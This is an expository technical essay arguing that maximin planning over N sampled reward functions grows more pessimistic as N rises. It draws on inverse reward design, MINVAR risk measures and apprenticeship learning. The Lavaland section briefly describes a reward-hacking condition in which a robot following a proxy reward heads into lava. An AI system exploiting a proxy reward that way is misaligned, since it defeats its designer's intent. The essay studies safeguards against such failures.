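# Why the worst case over sampled reward functions grows more extreme as more samples are drawn

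## Planning against the worst of several sampled reward functions

Worst-case planning over sampled reward functions is a method for choosing a robot's actions when its designer has not managed to specify exactly what she wants. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes. The planner, the program that chooses the actions, starts from a probability distribution over the reward functions the designer might have meant. It draws N of them at random, scores each available plan under all N, and picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. This makes the robot cautious, and how cautious depends on N. With the same map and probability distribution, the robot can become more cautious when the planner draws 1,000 reward functions instead of 10, even though the extra draws contain no new information about the designer's wishes. People often set N by the computing time they can spare, so a setting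 that seems to affect only numerical precision also determines how much risk the robot takes.

Suppose a robot has to reach a target and loses 1 point for every cell of dirt it crosses. The shortcut crosses six cells of dirt and two of lava, while the detour crosses twelve cells of dirt. The designer never mentioned lava, so the planner treats the score of a lava cell as a normally distributed unknown with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. On average the shortcut scores −8 and the detour −12. The shortcut does worse than the detour only if a lava cell scores below −3, which has a probability of about 2.3%. Ten draws include such a value about one time in five, so a planner with ten draws will usually send the robot across the lava. A thousand draws include about 23 such values on average, so the planner will practically always choose the detour.

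### Returns as weighted feature counts

The example has the form that most of the literature on this problem uses. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe each plan, or trajectory ξ, by a vector φ(ξ) of feature counts: the total amount of each feature that the plan collects. A reward function is then a vector w of weights, one per feature, and the return of the plan is the weighted sum

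R(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ).

The shortcut has feature counts (6, 2) for dirt and lava, and the detour has (12, 0). The shortcut returns −8 and the detour −12 under the weights (−1, −1). Under (−1, −5), the shortcut returns −16 and the detour still returns −12, so the detour becomes better. Each weight vector is one reward hypothesis, a candidate for what the designer truly wants.

Linearity is less restrictive than it may seem, because the features can be nonlinear functions of the robot's situation, as Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But it makes the choice of features important. If they record terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, probably no weight vector comes close to the true reward, in which case no number of draws will produce one.

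For a fixed plan ξ, the feature counts φ(ξ) are constant, but the return is a random variable because the weights are uncertain. The weights follow the posterior, the probability distribution over reward hypotheses after the planner has taken the evidence into account. The mean return is the mean weight vector times φ(ξ), and the variance is φ(ξ)ᵀ Σ φ(ξ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. A plan that collects a lot of a feature with a poorly known weight therefore has a wide return distribution. In the example, the detour's return has no spread because the dirt weight is known, while the shortcut's return has a standard deviation of 2, one unit for each cell of lava.

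### Two kinds of evidence about the designer

In inverse reward design the evidence is a reward function that the designer has already written. The planner does not take it literally. The designer tuned it while watching, or imagining, a robot in some training environment, and it is informative only about the trade-offs that came up there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a likelihood. Write v for the weights she wrote down (the proxy) and φ_v for the average feature counts of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment. If her true weights are w, the probability that she writes v is

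P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ_v).

A proxy becomes more likely as the true value of the behaviour that it produces in training rises. The number β sets how good a reward designer she is: at β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and at large β she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ_v) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ_u) over every proxy u that she could have written instead.

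If the training map contains no lava, the lava count is zero in φ_v and in φ_u for every alternative proxy. The lava weight is then multiplied by zero in the numerator and throughout Z(w), so it drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. It makes no difference whether the designer set that weight to zero or to a large bonus, because no choice of lava weight could have changed what she saw during development. The method thus identifies where a designed reward deserves little trust.

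The normalising term Z(w) takes a lot of computation because each proxy in it requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a finite set of sampled proxies. The other uses the normalising term from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. This is equivalent to treating the designed reward as if it were β demonstrations in the training environment whose feature counts average φ_v.

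Real demonstrations are the other source of a posterior. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, the planner observes a set of states s and the actions a that a demonstrator took in them. As Brown and Niekum set it out, the likelihood of each choice is

P(a | s, w) = exp(c Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the return, under the weights w, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions b open to the demonstrator. The constant c plays the part that β has in inverse reward design. Hypotheses under which the observed actions were nearly the best ones available gain probability, and a few clumsy actions do not rule out a hypothesis altogether. Many hypotheses will fit any given set of demonstrations. Some do so trivially: multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the optimal behaviour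 unchanged, so Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

Neither posterior has a formula that gives the worst case directly, so in practice people work with samples. When the posterior comes from demonstrations, they usually draw the samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step proposes a new weight vector and solves a planning problem to find its likelihood. This makes sampling slow, so someone might reasonably stop at the number of samples that fits the available time.

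### Why the average throws the uncertainty away

When rewards are linear, choosing the plan with the highest average return over the posterior ignores how uncertain the reward weights are. The average of w·φ(ξ) over the posterior equals the average w times φ(ξ), so the robot plans as if the mean weight vector were the true one. Two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to the same plan, even if one puts the weight on lava in a narrow range and the other spreads it over a wide one.

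Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let a designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, combine the rewards into one posterior, and plan on its mean. They call the approach simple and acknowledge that it disregards reward uncertainty. That is reasonable for their purpose of making reward design quicker and easier, but it suits a robot poorly when it meets terrain nobody thought about. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising expected reward would not differ much from following the literal proxy. Under a symmetric prior, unforeseen terrain is as likely to be a magic carpet that carries the robot straight to the gold as it is to be lava, so a plan that maximises expected reward may go straight through it.

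The host, Daniel Filan, raised the standard objection that a rational agent should maximise expected utility. Hadfield-Menell answered that the prior is wrong in a known direction. Researchers use a Gaussian prior because it is convenient, but real failures include catastrophes and dead ends that a symmetric bell curve does not represent. Filan pointed out that fat tails would not help if they were symmetric. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the bad tail should be fat, and suggested that changing the planner's objective might be easier than engineering such a prior. On this view, risk aversion stands in for a belief about how badly things can go. The argument seems sound, but it does not explain why the strength of that belief should depend on the number of weight vectors drawn.

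### The maximin rule

The objective that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put in place of the average is the worst case over a sample. The planner draws weight vectors w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and solves

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i·φ(ξ).

For each plan, the planner computes N returns, one under each sampled reward function, and keeps the lowest, called the sampled minimum. It then chooses the plan with the highest sampled minimum. This version uses a single reward function to score the whole plan, while a stricter version takes the minimum separately at every step. Both versions need a common reference point for the returns (a baseline), because otherwise arbitrary constants in the inferred rewards can determine which reward function counts as worst.

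Linear programming can solve this problem directly. Ordinary planning methods cannot, because the lowest return of a whole trajectory is not a sum of rewards for single states. The linear program maximises a number t, subject to the requirement that the plan's return be at least t under each of the sampled reward functions w₁ to w_N. Each draw adds one constraint, so the best achievable t can fall or stay the same but cannot rise.

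As the number of sampled reward functions grows, a plan's mean return over them settles near the posterior mean, and past some point more samples barely change it. For a planner like that of Ratner and colleagues, drawing more samples therefore improves the estimate until it is accurate enough. The minimum return can keep falling, because each additional reward function might give the plan a lower return than all the others so far.

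The sampled rule is also milder than a worst case over every reward function the posterior allows. Brown and Niekum argue against that absolute version for learning from demonstrations. They want to bound policy loss, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one, and they note that a worst-case bound responds to adversarial reward functions that are highly unlikely given the demonstrations, which makes it too loose to be of much use. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a small sample, since it will seldom contain a very unlikely reward function. But the rule that looks moderate at N = 10 moves toward the absolute worst case as N grows, and its definition doesn't specify the sample size at which it stops being moderate.

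*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, still lists planning against the worst case, per state or per trajectory, among the ways to obtain a policy whose rewards vary little under the posterior.

### The Lavaland experiment

The main evidence that worst-case planning helps comes from Lavaland, a gridworld that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built to test it. A robot moves in four directions across dirt, grass and target cells. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The designer writes a proxy reward for a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then plans on a test map of 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

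In two of the four conditions the robot can tell the terrain types apart. The first tests an unforeseen side effect, in which the robot has a feature for lava but the designer never had a reason to set its weight. The second tests reward hacking, where a robot collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Two sensors with three features each give matching readings for every cell in training, but on the test map one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as a target. A literal planner heads for the lava if its proxy relies on the sensor that reads lava as a target. Under the posterior, a hypothesis that relies on the other sensor is just as likely, so a worst-case planner prefers a target on which both sensors agree.

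In the other two conditions, the robot doesn't observe the terrain type directly. It receives a vector of 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution specific to the cell's terrain, and no single number indicates lava. The designer intends rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, she fits her proxy by linear regression on 1,000 examples of those three terrains. In the other, a classifier sorts each cell into one of the three types, and the proxy assigns a reward based on that type.

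Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared a planner that took the proxy literally with planners that combined the inverse-reward-design posterior and risk-averse planning, one for each approximation of the normalising term. The risk-averse planners entered lava less often in both of the simple conditions. The results were similar with raw observations, even though the designer had forgotten lava and the robot had no feature for it. The classifier condition was far harder for every method. A classifier trained without lava has to assign it to one of the categories it was trained on, and when a map has several lava cells, there is a fair chance that at least one will be classified as a target. The inference is also less reliable in this condition because it uses the classifier's output instead of the raw observations.

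These results support combining the posterior with worst-case planning, but they do not separate the effects of the two, because no condition used the posterior with average-return planning. The linearity argument above suggests that the posterior alone would have changed little. The measure also counts only lava entries, so a robot that stayed at its starting point would earn a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as readily as bad ones. Counting lava entries does not measure that loss, which one would expect to grow with the number of samples.

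The paper does not give the number of reward hypotheses the planner used to compute each worst case in Lavaland. The N in its formula for the normalising term counts sampled proxies, and the 1,000 examples in the regression condition are patches of terrain.

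## What the smallest of N samples measures

The effect of N is easiest to see for a single fixed plan. Let X = w·φ(ξ) be the plan's return under a reward hypothesis w drawn from the posterior. Let F(x) be the posterior probability that the return is at most x, and suppose for now that F is continuous, so that no single return has positive probability. The sampled minimum, M_N, is the smallest of N independent draws of X. Statisticians call the k-th smallest value in a sample the k-th order statistic, so M_N is the first order statistic.

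M_N lies above x exactly when all N returns do. Each return lies above x with probability 1 − F(x), so

P(M_N > x) = (1 − F(x))^N.

In the lava example, the one-in-five chance for ten draws is 1 − 0.977^10.

### How much of the posterior lies below the minimum

A minimum of −14 means little to someone who doesn't know the scale of the rewards. A more useful number is U = F(M_N), the posterior probability of a return lower than the sampled minimum. When F is continuous, F(X) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the formula above becomes

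P(U > u) = (1 − u)^N.

This is the Beta(1, N) distribution, whose mean is 1/(N + 1). On average, about 9% of the posterior lies below the sampled minimum at N = 10, 1% at N = 100 and 0.1% at N = 1,000. These figures don't depend on the shape of F, so they hold for every plan with a continuous return distribution.

We can also find the mean without calculus. Suppose the planner draws one more hypothesis. Each of the N + 1 returns is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new one is the lowest with probability 1/(N + 1). The new return is the lowest exactly when it falls below the old minimum, so the posterior probability below the old minimum must average 1/(N + 1).

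U varies a lot around this average from run to run. At N = 10 its standard deviation is 8%, almost as large as its mean, and it falls between 0.5% and 26% in nine runs out of ten. Two robots with the same posterior and the same N can therefore plan against different levels of risk. The distribution of U can also be used to attach a confidence level to a sampled minimum.

### Extra draws never raise the minimum

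When the planner adds a draw to an existing sample, the new minimum is the smaller of the old minimum and the new return:

M_(N+1) = min(M_N, X_(N+1)) ≤ M_N.

This holds for every sequence of draws and every posterior, continuous or not. If the planner instead discards the old sample and draws a larger one, the new minimum can be higher by luck. With separate samples of 10 and 1,000, the lowest of all the returns is in the smaller sample only about 1% of the time (10/1,010).

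The decline is easy to miss because it comes in rare steps. If returns are continuously distributed, the draw after the N-th sets a new low with probability 1/(N + 1), so draws 101 through 1,000 produce only 2.3 new lows on average. Doubling the sample to test for convergence leaves the minimum unchanged half the time, whatever the distribution, because the lowest of 2N returns is as likely to be in the first half of the sample as in the second. Seeing no change between 500 draws and 1,000 is therefore very weak evidence about the minimum of 10,000.

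### The tail of the return distribution sets the speed

Each tenfold increase in N cuts the share of the posterior below the minimum to about a tenth of what it was, for every plan. How much the minimum return falls depends on the lower tail of the plan's return distribution.

| | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average posterior share below the minimum | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
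| Expected minimum: uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| Expected minimum: normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −1.54 | −2.51 | −3.24 |
| Expected minimum: power-law tail, exponent 2 | −5.7 | −17.7 | −56.1 |
| Chance of drawing a hypothesis of probability 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |

A uniform return between a and b has an expected minimum of a + (b − a)/(N + 1). With 100 draws, this is above a by less than 1% of the range, so further draws barely lower it. For other returns with a lower limit, the minimum can approach that limit much more slowly. Brown and Niekum's normalisation, which makes the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, puts a limit on every return. The worst hypothesis for a plan then gives a weight of −1 to the feature that the plan collects most of and 0 to the others. With six features, few hypotheses lie near this one. If the posterior density there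 is positive and finite, the gap between the minimum and the limit shrinks only as N^(−1/5), so making it ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as many draws.

For a normal distribution the expected minimum has no floor, but it falls slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln N. Reaching five standard deviations below the mean takes about two million draws. In the lava example, where the shortcut's return has mean −8 and standard deviation 2, the expected minimum is −11.1 at N = 10, −13.0 at N = 100 and −14.5 at N = 1,000. The detour's certain −12 lies between the first two of these figures. More generally, if the posterior over weights is normal with mean w̄ and covariance matrix Σ, the expected minimum of a plan is

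w̄·φ(ξ) − γ_N √(φ(ξ)ᵀ Σ φ(ξ)),

where γ_N is 1.54, 2.51 or 3.24 at the three sample counts. N enters only through γ_N, which sets how many points of average return the planner would give up to remove one point of standard deviation.

The expected minimum is much more sensitive to N when the tail follows a power law. The table uses a return that falls below −x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. The magnitude of its expected minimum grows as the square root of N, so drawing a hundred times as many samples makes it about ten times larger. With exponent a instead of 2, it grows as N^(1/a). The prior that Hadfield-Menell favoured, which has a fat tail only on the bad side, would therefore make the planner's behaviour depend more strongly on N.

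The table's last row drops the assumption of continuity. Suppose one reward hypothesis, such as that lava destroys the robot, has posterior probability 1% and is by far the worst for the plan. It has no effect on the sampled minimum until the planner draws it, and then it alone determines the minimum. The chance that a sample includes it reaches 50% at N = 69. Planning on the average return would give the hypothesis a weight of 1% at every N, while under the sampled minimum its average weight is about 10% at N = 10, 63% at N = 100 and almost 100% at N = 1,000.

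### The expected minimum as a reweighted average

The same weighting appears when F is continuous. Differentiating the formula for P(M_N > x) gives the density of the sampled minimum, N (1 − F(x))^(N−1) f(x), where f is the density of the return. The expected sampled minimum is therefore

E[M_N] = ∫ x · N (1 − F(x))^(N−1) · f(x) dx.

Without the factor N (1 − F(x))^(N−1), this would be the ordinary posterior mean. The factor averages 1 over the posterior, so it only shifts weight between returns. At the bottom of the distribution, where F is near 0, the factor is close to N. At the median it is N/2^(N−1), which is about 0.02 when N = 10.

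At N = 1 the factor is 1 everywhere and the planner maximises average return. At N = 10, the worst 23% of returns count for more than their posterior probability and the rest count for less. At N = 100 the extra weight goes to the worst 4.5%, and at N = 1,000 to the worst 0.7%. On average, a planner that draws more hypotheses acts on a more pessimistic version of the same posterior, so N is a risk-aversion parameter.

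The weights depend on how each hypothesis ranks for the plan being evaluated, so no single pessimistic posterior works for all plans. A hypothesis that penalizes lava gets extra weight when the planner evaluates the shortcut but not when it evaluates the detour. Building the same caution into the prior would require a different prior for each plan.

### MINVAR

The expected sampled minimum has a history in mathematical finance. Cherny and Madan (2006), in *Coherent Measurement of Factor Risks*, proposed measuring the risk of a portfolio with profit X as

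ρ_α(X) = −E[min(X₁, …, X_α)],

where X₁ to X_α are independent copies of X. Their measure is the expected sampled minimum with its sign reversed, and their α is N. They called it Alpha V@R and stated directly that a higher α means more risk aversion. Their general definition also allows fractional values such as α = 2.5, since the weighting formula still makes sense there. Nobody can draw two and a half reward functions, so the parameter has a meaning apart from the counting of samples.

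The measure later became known as MINVAR. Cherny and Madan's *New Measures for Performance Evaluation* (2009) develops four related ways of scoring cash flows by how much stress they can withstand. Eberlein and Madan's *Maximally Acceptable Portfolios* (2009) gives MINVAR as the first of the four and defines it by the distortion 1 − (1 − y)^(1+γ), which turns the cumulative probability y of a loss into a larger one. With N = 1 + γ and y = F(x), the distortion equals the probability that the smallest of N samples is x or lower. *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning* (2024) lists the same formula among the standard distortion risk measures.

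MINVAR is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies a set of axioms that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in the 1990s. *CAPM, Rewards, and Empirical Asset Pricing with Coherent Risk* (Cherny and Madan, 2006) restates them. In planning, a plan that does at least as well as another under every reward hypothesis must get at least as high a score. Multiplying every hypothesis by the same positive number must multiply the score by that number, so the choice of plan cannot depend on the units of reward. Adding the same constant to the return under every hypothesis must add that constant to the score. This last axiom does not cover constants that differ between hypotheses, which are the reason a planner needs a baseline.

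The remaining main axiom concerns sums. Split a plan into two legs, with returns X and Y that depend on the same reward hypothesis. In any sample, the lowest total return is at least the lowest return of the first leg plus the lowest return of the second, because the two lows may come from different hypotheses:

min_i (X_i + Y_i) ≥ min_i X_i + min_i Y_i.

Taking expectations of both sides of the inequality gives the axiom. *On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR* (2017) proves it this way for losses, with maxima in place of minima. By the same inequality, the planner's rule is stricter when it takes the minimum separately at each step, because each step can then have its own worst hypothesis, even when no single hypothesis is that bad for all the steps together.

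Cherny and Madan called the family the best one-parameter family of coherent risk measures, partly because it takes the whole distribution into account and is easy to estimate. Eberlein and Madan find it too lenient for investors who fear large losses, because it never multiplies the probability of a loss by more than N, however large the loss is. At N = 10, a hypothesis with a probability of 1% can get a weight of at most 10%. The usual complaint that worst-case planning is too harsh also comes from this cap, which rises with every draw.

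Eberlein and Madan also warn against treating the parameter as a degree of risk aversion, for two reasons. The first is specific to markets. They calculate the highest parameter value at which a portfolio remains acceptable, so the market limits how high it can go. A planner takes N as an input, and only computing time limits it. The second reason does apply to planners. Raising N changes the probabilities of returns but not the value of each return, whereas economists usually describe risk aversion by a utility function that makes each further gain worth less. N is a risk-aversion parameter in Cherny and Madan's sense, but it would be a mistake to translate it into the curvature of a utility function.

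### The same weights under uncertain dynamics

Two groups in reinforcement learning have deliberately used sample size to control pessimism. Both assume the reward function is known and study uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions, so their results apply to reward hypotheses only where the mathematics is the same.

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, train a policy from recorded data alone. At each simulated step, they draw N candidate models of the environment and continue with the one that ranks k-th from the bottom. They prove that this is equivalent to planning with a reweighted belief over models. For k = 1, the weights are proportional to (1 − F)^(N−1), as they are for the sampled minimum of a return. They also prove that a policy's value under this scheme falls as N grows, and they use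 N and k to set the degree of pessimism.

Their method draws new models at every step, so the pessimism compounds along a trajectory, whereas a reward planner draws its hypotheses once and scores the whole plan. In one of their experiments, a simulated two-legged walker trained against the worst of ten models scored 33.3 in the pessimistic simulation and 82.6 in the true environment, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Ten reward hypotheses should therefore produce a smaller gap.

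*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) replaces the single low-ranking model with a weighted average of the k worst out of N. Lin and colleagues prove that with k fixed, the pessimistic estimate of a policy's expected value cannot rise as N grows, though this does not guarantee that true performance will fall too. They then held k at 5 and raised N from 5 to 12. The score in the true environment fell from 119.9 to 112.6 on a hopping robot, from 118.0 to 108.2 on the walker and from 113.9 to 106.4 on a running robot, although two of the three scores rose a little between N = 6 and N = 8. The experiment shows that too much caution can lower true performance, which the count of lava entries in Lavaland could not show. Lin and colleagues also report that training time grows in proportion to N.

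### Does a larger sample give a better estimate?

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the posterior mean, which is probably where the habit of drawing as many as possible comes from. This argument for a large N works only if there is a fixed quantity to estimate, the estimate gets closer to it as samples accumulate, and there is some reason to think that a closer estimate serves the designer.

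The mean return does not depend on N, but the expected minimum of N draws, E[M_N], does. The sampled minimum from N draws is an unbiased estimate of E[M_N] for that N only. For the shortcut, the expected minimum of ten draws is −11.1, and a planner who estimates it with the minimum of 1,000 draws will get a value 3.4 points too low on average, so the extra 990 draws make the estimate worse. The sampled minimum does approach one fixed target as N grows, the support boundary, which is the lowest return that the posterior does not rule out. For a normal posterior this boundary is minus infinity. Treating it as the real target commits the planner to the absolute worst case and makes the minimum of a small sample merely a bad approximation to it. Few people who plan with ten samples would accept that this is what they are trying to estimate.

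Drawing more samples reduces the spread of U roughly as 1/N, but whether it reduces the spread of the minimum in units of return depends on the tail. That spread shrinks quickly for a uniform distribution and slowly for a normal one, from 0.59 standard deviations at N = 10 to 0.35 at N = 1,000. For a power-law tail, it grows in proportion to the minimum itself.

The last part of the argument confuses draws with data. Let D stand for the evidence about the designer and w* for her true reward. The planner generates its draws from a posterior that already includes D, without any further contact with her, and so

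P(w* | D, w₁, …, w_N) = P(w* | D).

Drawing the lava weight a million times adds no information about lava beyond what was in the prior. If the designer writes a second reward function for a map with lava in it, and this halves the standard deviation of the lava weight but leaves its mean at −1, the shortcut's expected minimum at N = 1,000 rises from −14.5 to −11.2. Evidence can also make the shortcut look worse, if it reveals that she dreads lava. In both cases the planner's estimate of the shortcut changes because of something she did, whereas extra draws can only lower the minimum.

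The planner cannot inspect its posterior directly, but it can learn what the posterior contains by drawing samples. If it stops at ten draws, it will usually miss a catastrophic hypothesis of probability 1%. This is a good reason to draw many samples, but it doesn't justify letting that hypothesis fully determine the decision once it is drawn.

### A minimum with N fixed in advance

A designer can reasonably choose N as a level of caution, state it and keep it fixed. The expected minimum of ten draws is a coherent risk measure that is easy to describe. It is no less defensible than the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, which also requires someone to pick a number. Letting the computing budget determine N is a problem because a faster computer then makes the robot more cautious.

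Cherny and Madan's own estimation procedure avoids this. They fix α first, then choose a number of trials K, generate K separate blocks of α draws, and average the blocks' minima. Additional computing time is used to increase K, which makes the estimate more precise without changing the risk aversion. With 1,000 draws and α = 10, the planner has 100 blocks, and the average of their minima estimates the shortcut's −11.1 with a standard error of about 0.12, whereas the maximin planner treats all 1,000 draws as a single block.

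Another of their procedures uses all the draws at once. It sorts the T sampled returns from worst to best and gives the t-th one the weight

(1 − (t − 1)/T)^α − (1 − t/T)^α.

With T = 1,000 and α = 10, the lowest return gets a weight of 1%. Ordinary maximin over the same 1,000 draws would give it 100%.

A planner that takes the minimum of one block of ten only roughly follows this criterion. Its estimate for the shortcut has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so it will sometimes pick a plan that it would reject if it used the expected minimum. The stated N must also be the number of independent draws. Consecutive steps of a Markov chain are similar to one another, so 1,000 of them may produce no more caution than a much smaller independent sample.

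## Where the worst case ends up when samples are unlimited

The support of a posterior is the set of reward hypotheses that it does not rule out. More exactly, a weight vector w is in the support if every region around w, however small, has positive posterior probability. A plan's support boundary is its lowest return over this set:

b(ξ) = inf { w·φ(ξ) : w in the support }.

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which may be minus infinity.

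The sampled minimum converges to b(ξ) as N grows. It cannot go below b(ξ), because the planner never draws a hypothesis from outside the support. For any return x above b(ξ), some hypothesis in the support gives the plan less than x, and so do the hypotheses close to it. Together these hypotheses have a positive probability p, so the chance that N draws miss them all is (1 − p)^N, which goes to zero. The minimum therefore eventually drops below x, and it stays there because extra draws never raise it.

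If the support is bounded, the sampled minima of all plans approach their respective boundaries together. Once every hypothesis in the support lies within ε of some draw, each plan's sampled minimum is within ε‖φ(ξ)‖ of its boundary, where ‖φ(ξ)‖ is the length of the plan's feature-count vector. In the limit, a maximin planner picks the plan with the highest boundary.

The prior affects b(ξ) only through which hypotheses are in its support, not how probable they are. People often give the support less thought than any other part of a prior. In the lava example, the lava weight is normally distributed, so the shortcut's boundary is minus infinity. Cutting the distribution off at −5 removes about 0.003% of the probability and would hardly change any average, but it raises the boundary to −16.

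### Evidence does not move the boundary

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result, so a region of hypotheses with positive prior probability can have zero posterior probability only if the likelihood is zero there. In inverse reward design the likelihood is an exponential divided by a finite sum of exponentials, and in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning it is a product of such ratios, so neither is ever zero. The posterior therefore has the same support as the prior, and every plan has the same support boundary before and after the planner sees the evidence.

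Evidence changes how many draws it takes to get near the boundary. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal probability, and a demonstrator repeatedly chooses the same one of two actions. Her choice is better by 1 point under hypothesis A and worse by 1 point under B. With c = 1, each demonstration multiplies the odds of B by e^(−1), or about 0.37. The planner needs two draws on average to see B before any demonstration, about 22,000 after ten demonstrations, and about 485 million after twenty. B's probability never reaches zero, so with unlimited draws B still sets the worst case for any plan that does badly under it.

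Nobody draws 485 million reward functions, so evidence protects a real planner from hypotheses that it strongly contradicts, but only for the weights that the evidence concerns. If the training map has no lava, the planner finds extreme lava weights as quickly as if the designer had written nothing.

By contrast, a model that treats the designer or demonstrator as perfect gives zero likelihood to any reward function under which she made a mistake. Evidence can therefore shrink the support, but one mistake can also rule out the true reward.

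Another way to make the worst case depend on evidence is to take it over a smaller set. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) does this for rewards learned from people's choices between alternatives. Its pessimistic planner considers only weight vectors within a certain distance of the best estimate, chosen so that the true weights lie within it with probability at least 1 − δ. The distance shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. More data makes this planner less pessimistic, but extra computing time does not change its worst case.

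### Weights on the unit sphere

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) presents BROIL, a method that plans using a posterior over reward functions learned from demonstrations. Every sampled weight vector has length 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards. BROIL does not use the sampled minimum, but we can use its posterior to see where that minimum would end up with unlimited samples.

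The limit takes a short derivation. Let μ be the plan's feature counts, averaged over chance events if there are any, and assume that the prior gives positive probability to every region of the sphere. No finite set of demonstrations changes that, so the support is the whole sphere. The return w·μ equals ‖μ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and μ. It is lowest when w points in exactly the opposite direction to μ, which gives

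b = −‖μ‖.

The planner looks for the plan with the shortest vector of feature counts. Which features the plan collects and what the demonstrator did don't affect the choice. The shortcut's feature counts, (6, 2), have length √40, or about 6.3, and the detour's, (12, 0), have length 12, so with unlimited samples the robot crosses the lava. If the robot is free to stay put and collect nothing, it will do that instead, since zero is the best score available.

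Subtracting a baseline changes the result. If the baseline has feature counts μ_E, the same derivation applies to the difference μ − μ_E, and the limit is

b = −‖μ − μ_E‖.

The highest possible value is zero, and only a plan with the baseline's feature counts reaches it. If the demonstrations crossed ten cells of dirt and no lava on average, the shortcut scores −4.5 and the detour −2. The robot takes the detour because that plan resembles the demonstrations more closely, and a safe plan that resembled them less would score lower.

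Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that Abbeel and Ng's feature expectation matching (2004) has this same objective. It is a maximin problem over all weight vectors of length at most 1, and its solution minimises the Euclidean distance between the learner's feature counts and the expert's. A sampling planner with the demonstrator as its baseline becomes the same method as N grows. Ho and Ermon also prove that if the possible rewards are unrestricted, the learner must visit every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. They consider this useless in large environments, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves most states unvisited and the learner would have to avoid all of them.

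If a learner copies the expert closely enough that its feature counts are within ε of hers, its return is also within ε of hers under every weight vector of length at most 1, including the true one. But *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) points out that when the expert does badly, such a learner does almost as badly. In the paper's driving simulator, one expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. She averaged 2.23 collisions and 8.0 departures from the road per second, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched both figures.

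Syed and Schapire's own algorithm learned from the same expert to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. It also plans against the worst reward function, but it considers a smaller set of them. Their features measure things that are never bad, such as speed and the absence of a collision, so they allow only weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. With this restriction, a plan that beats the expert on every feature beats her under every reward function in the set. They note that adding a negated copy of each feature, which is equivalent to not knowing the signs of the weights, reduces the best worst-case advantage over the expert to zero, so the learner mimics her again.

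### LPAL

In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) solve this maximin problem directly with an algorithm called LPAL. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so a plan's worst case always puts all the weight on the feature where the plan does worst relative to the expert. The linear program therefore needs only one constraint per feature to cover every reward function in the set.

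In an appendix, Brown and colleagues derive a version that does not assume the signs. It allows any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, a set known as the L1 ball. The worst hypothesis again puts all its weight on one feature, the one with the largest mismatch in either direction, so the planner maximises

−max_j |μ_j − μ_E,j|,

where j runs over the features.

The limit on the unit sphere combines all the mismatches into a Euclidean distance, whereas LPAL uses only the largest. LPAL therefore ranks a plan that is off by 3 on each of three features above one that is off by 4 on one feature and exact on the others. The unit-sphere planner ranks the second plan higher, because its distance is 4 and the first's is about 5.2.

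Brown and colleagues object that LPAL assumes a reward function that punishes whatever the learner does most differently from the demonstrator, even if that reward function completely contradicts the demonstrations. The same objection applies to the sampled minimum when the number of samples, N, is unlimited. If the posterior uses Brown and Niekum's normalisation, which makes the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, and the prior covers all such weights, then maximin planning relative to the demonstrator approaches this version of LPAL as N grows, because the likelihood affects the sampled minimum only when N is finite.

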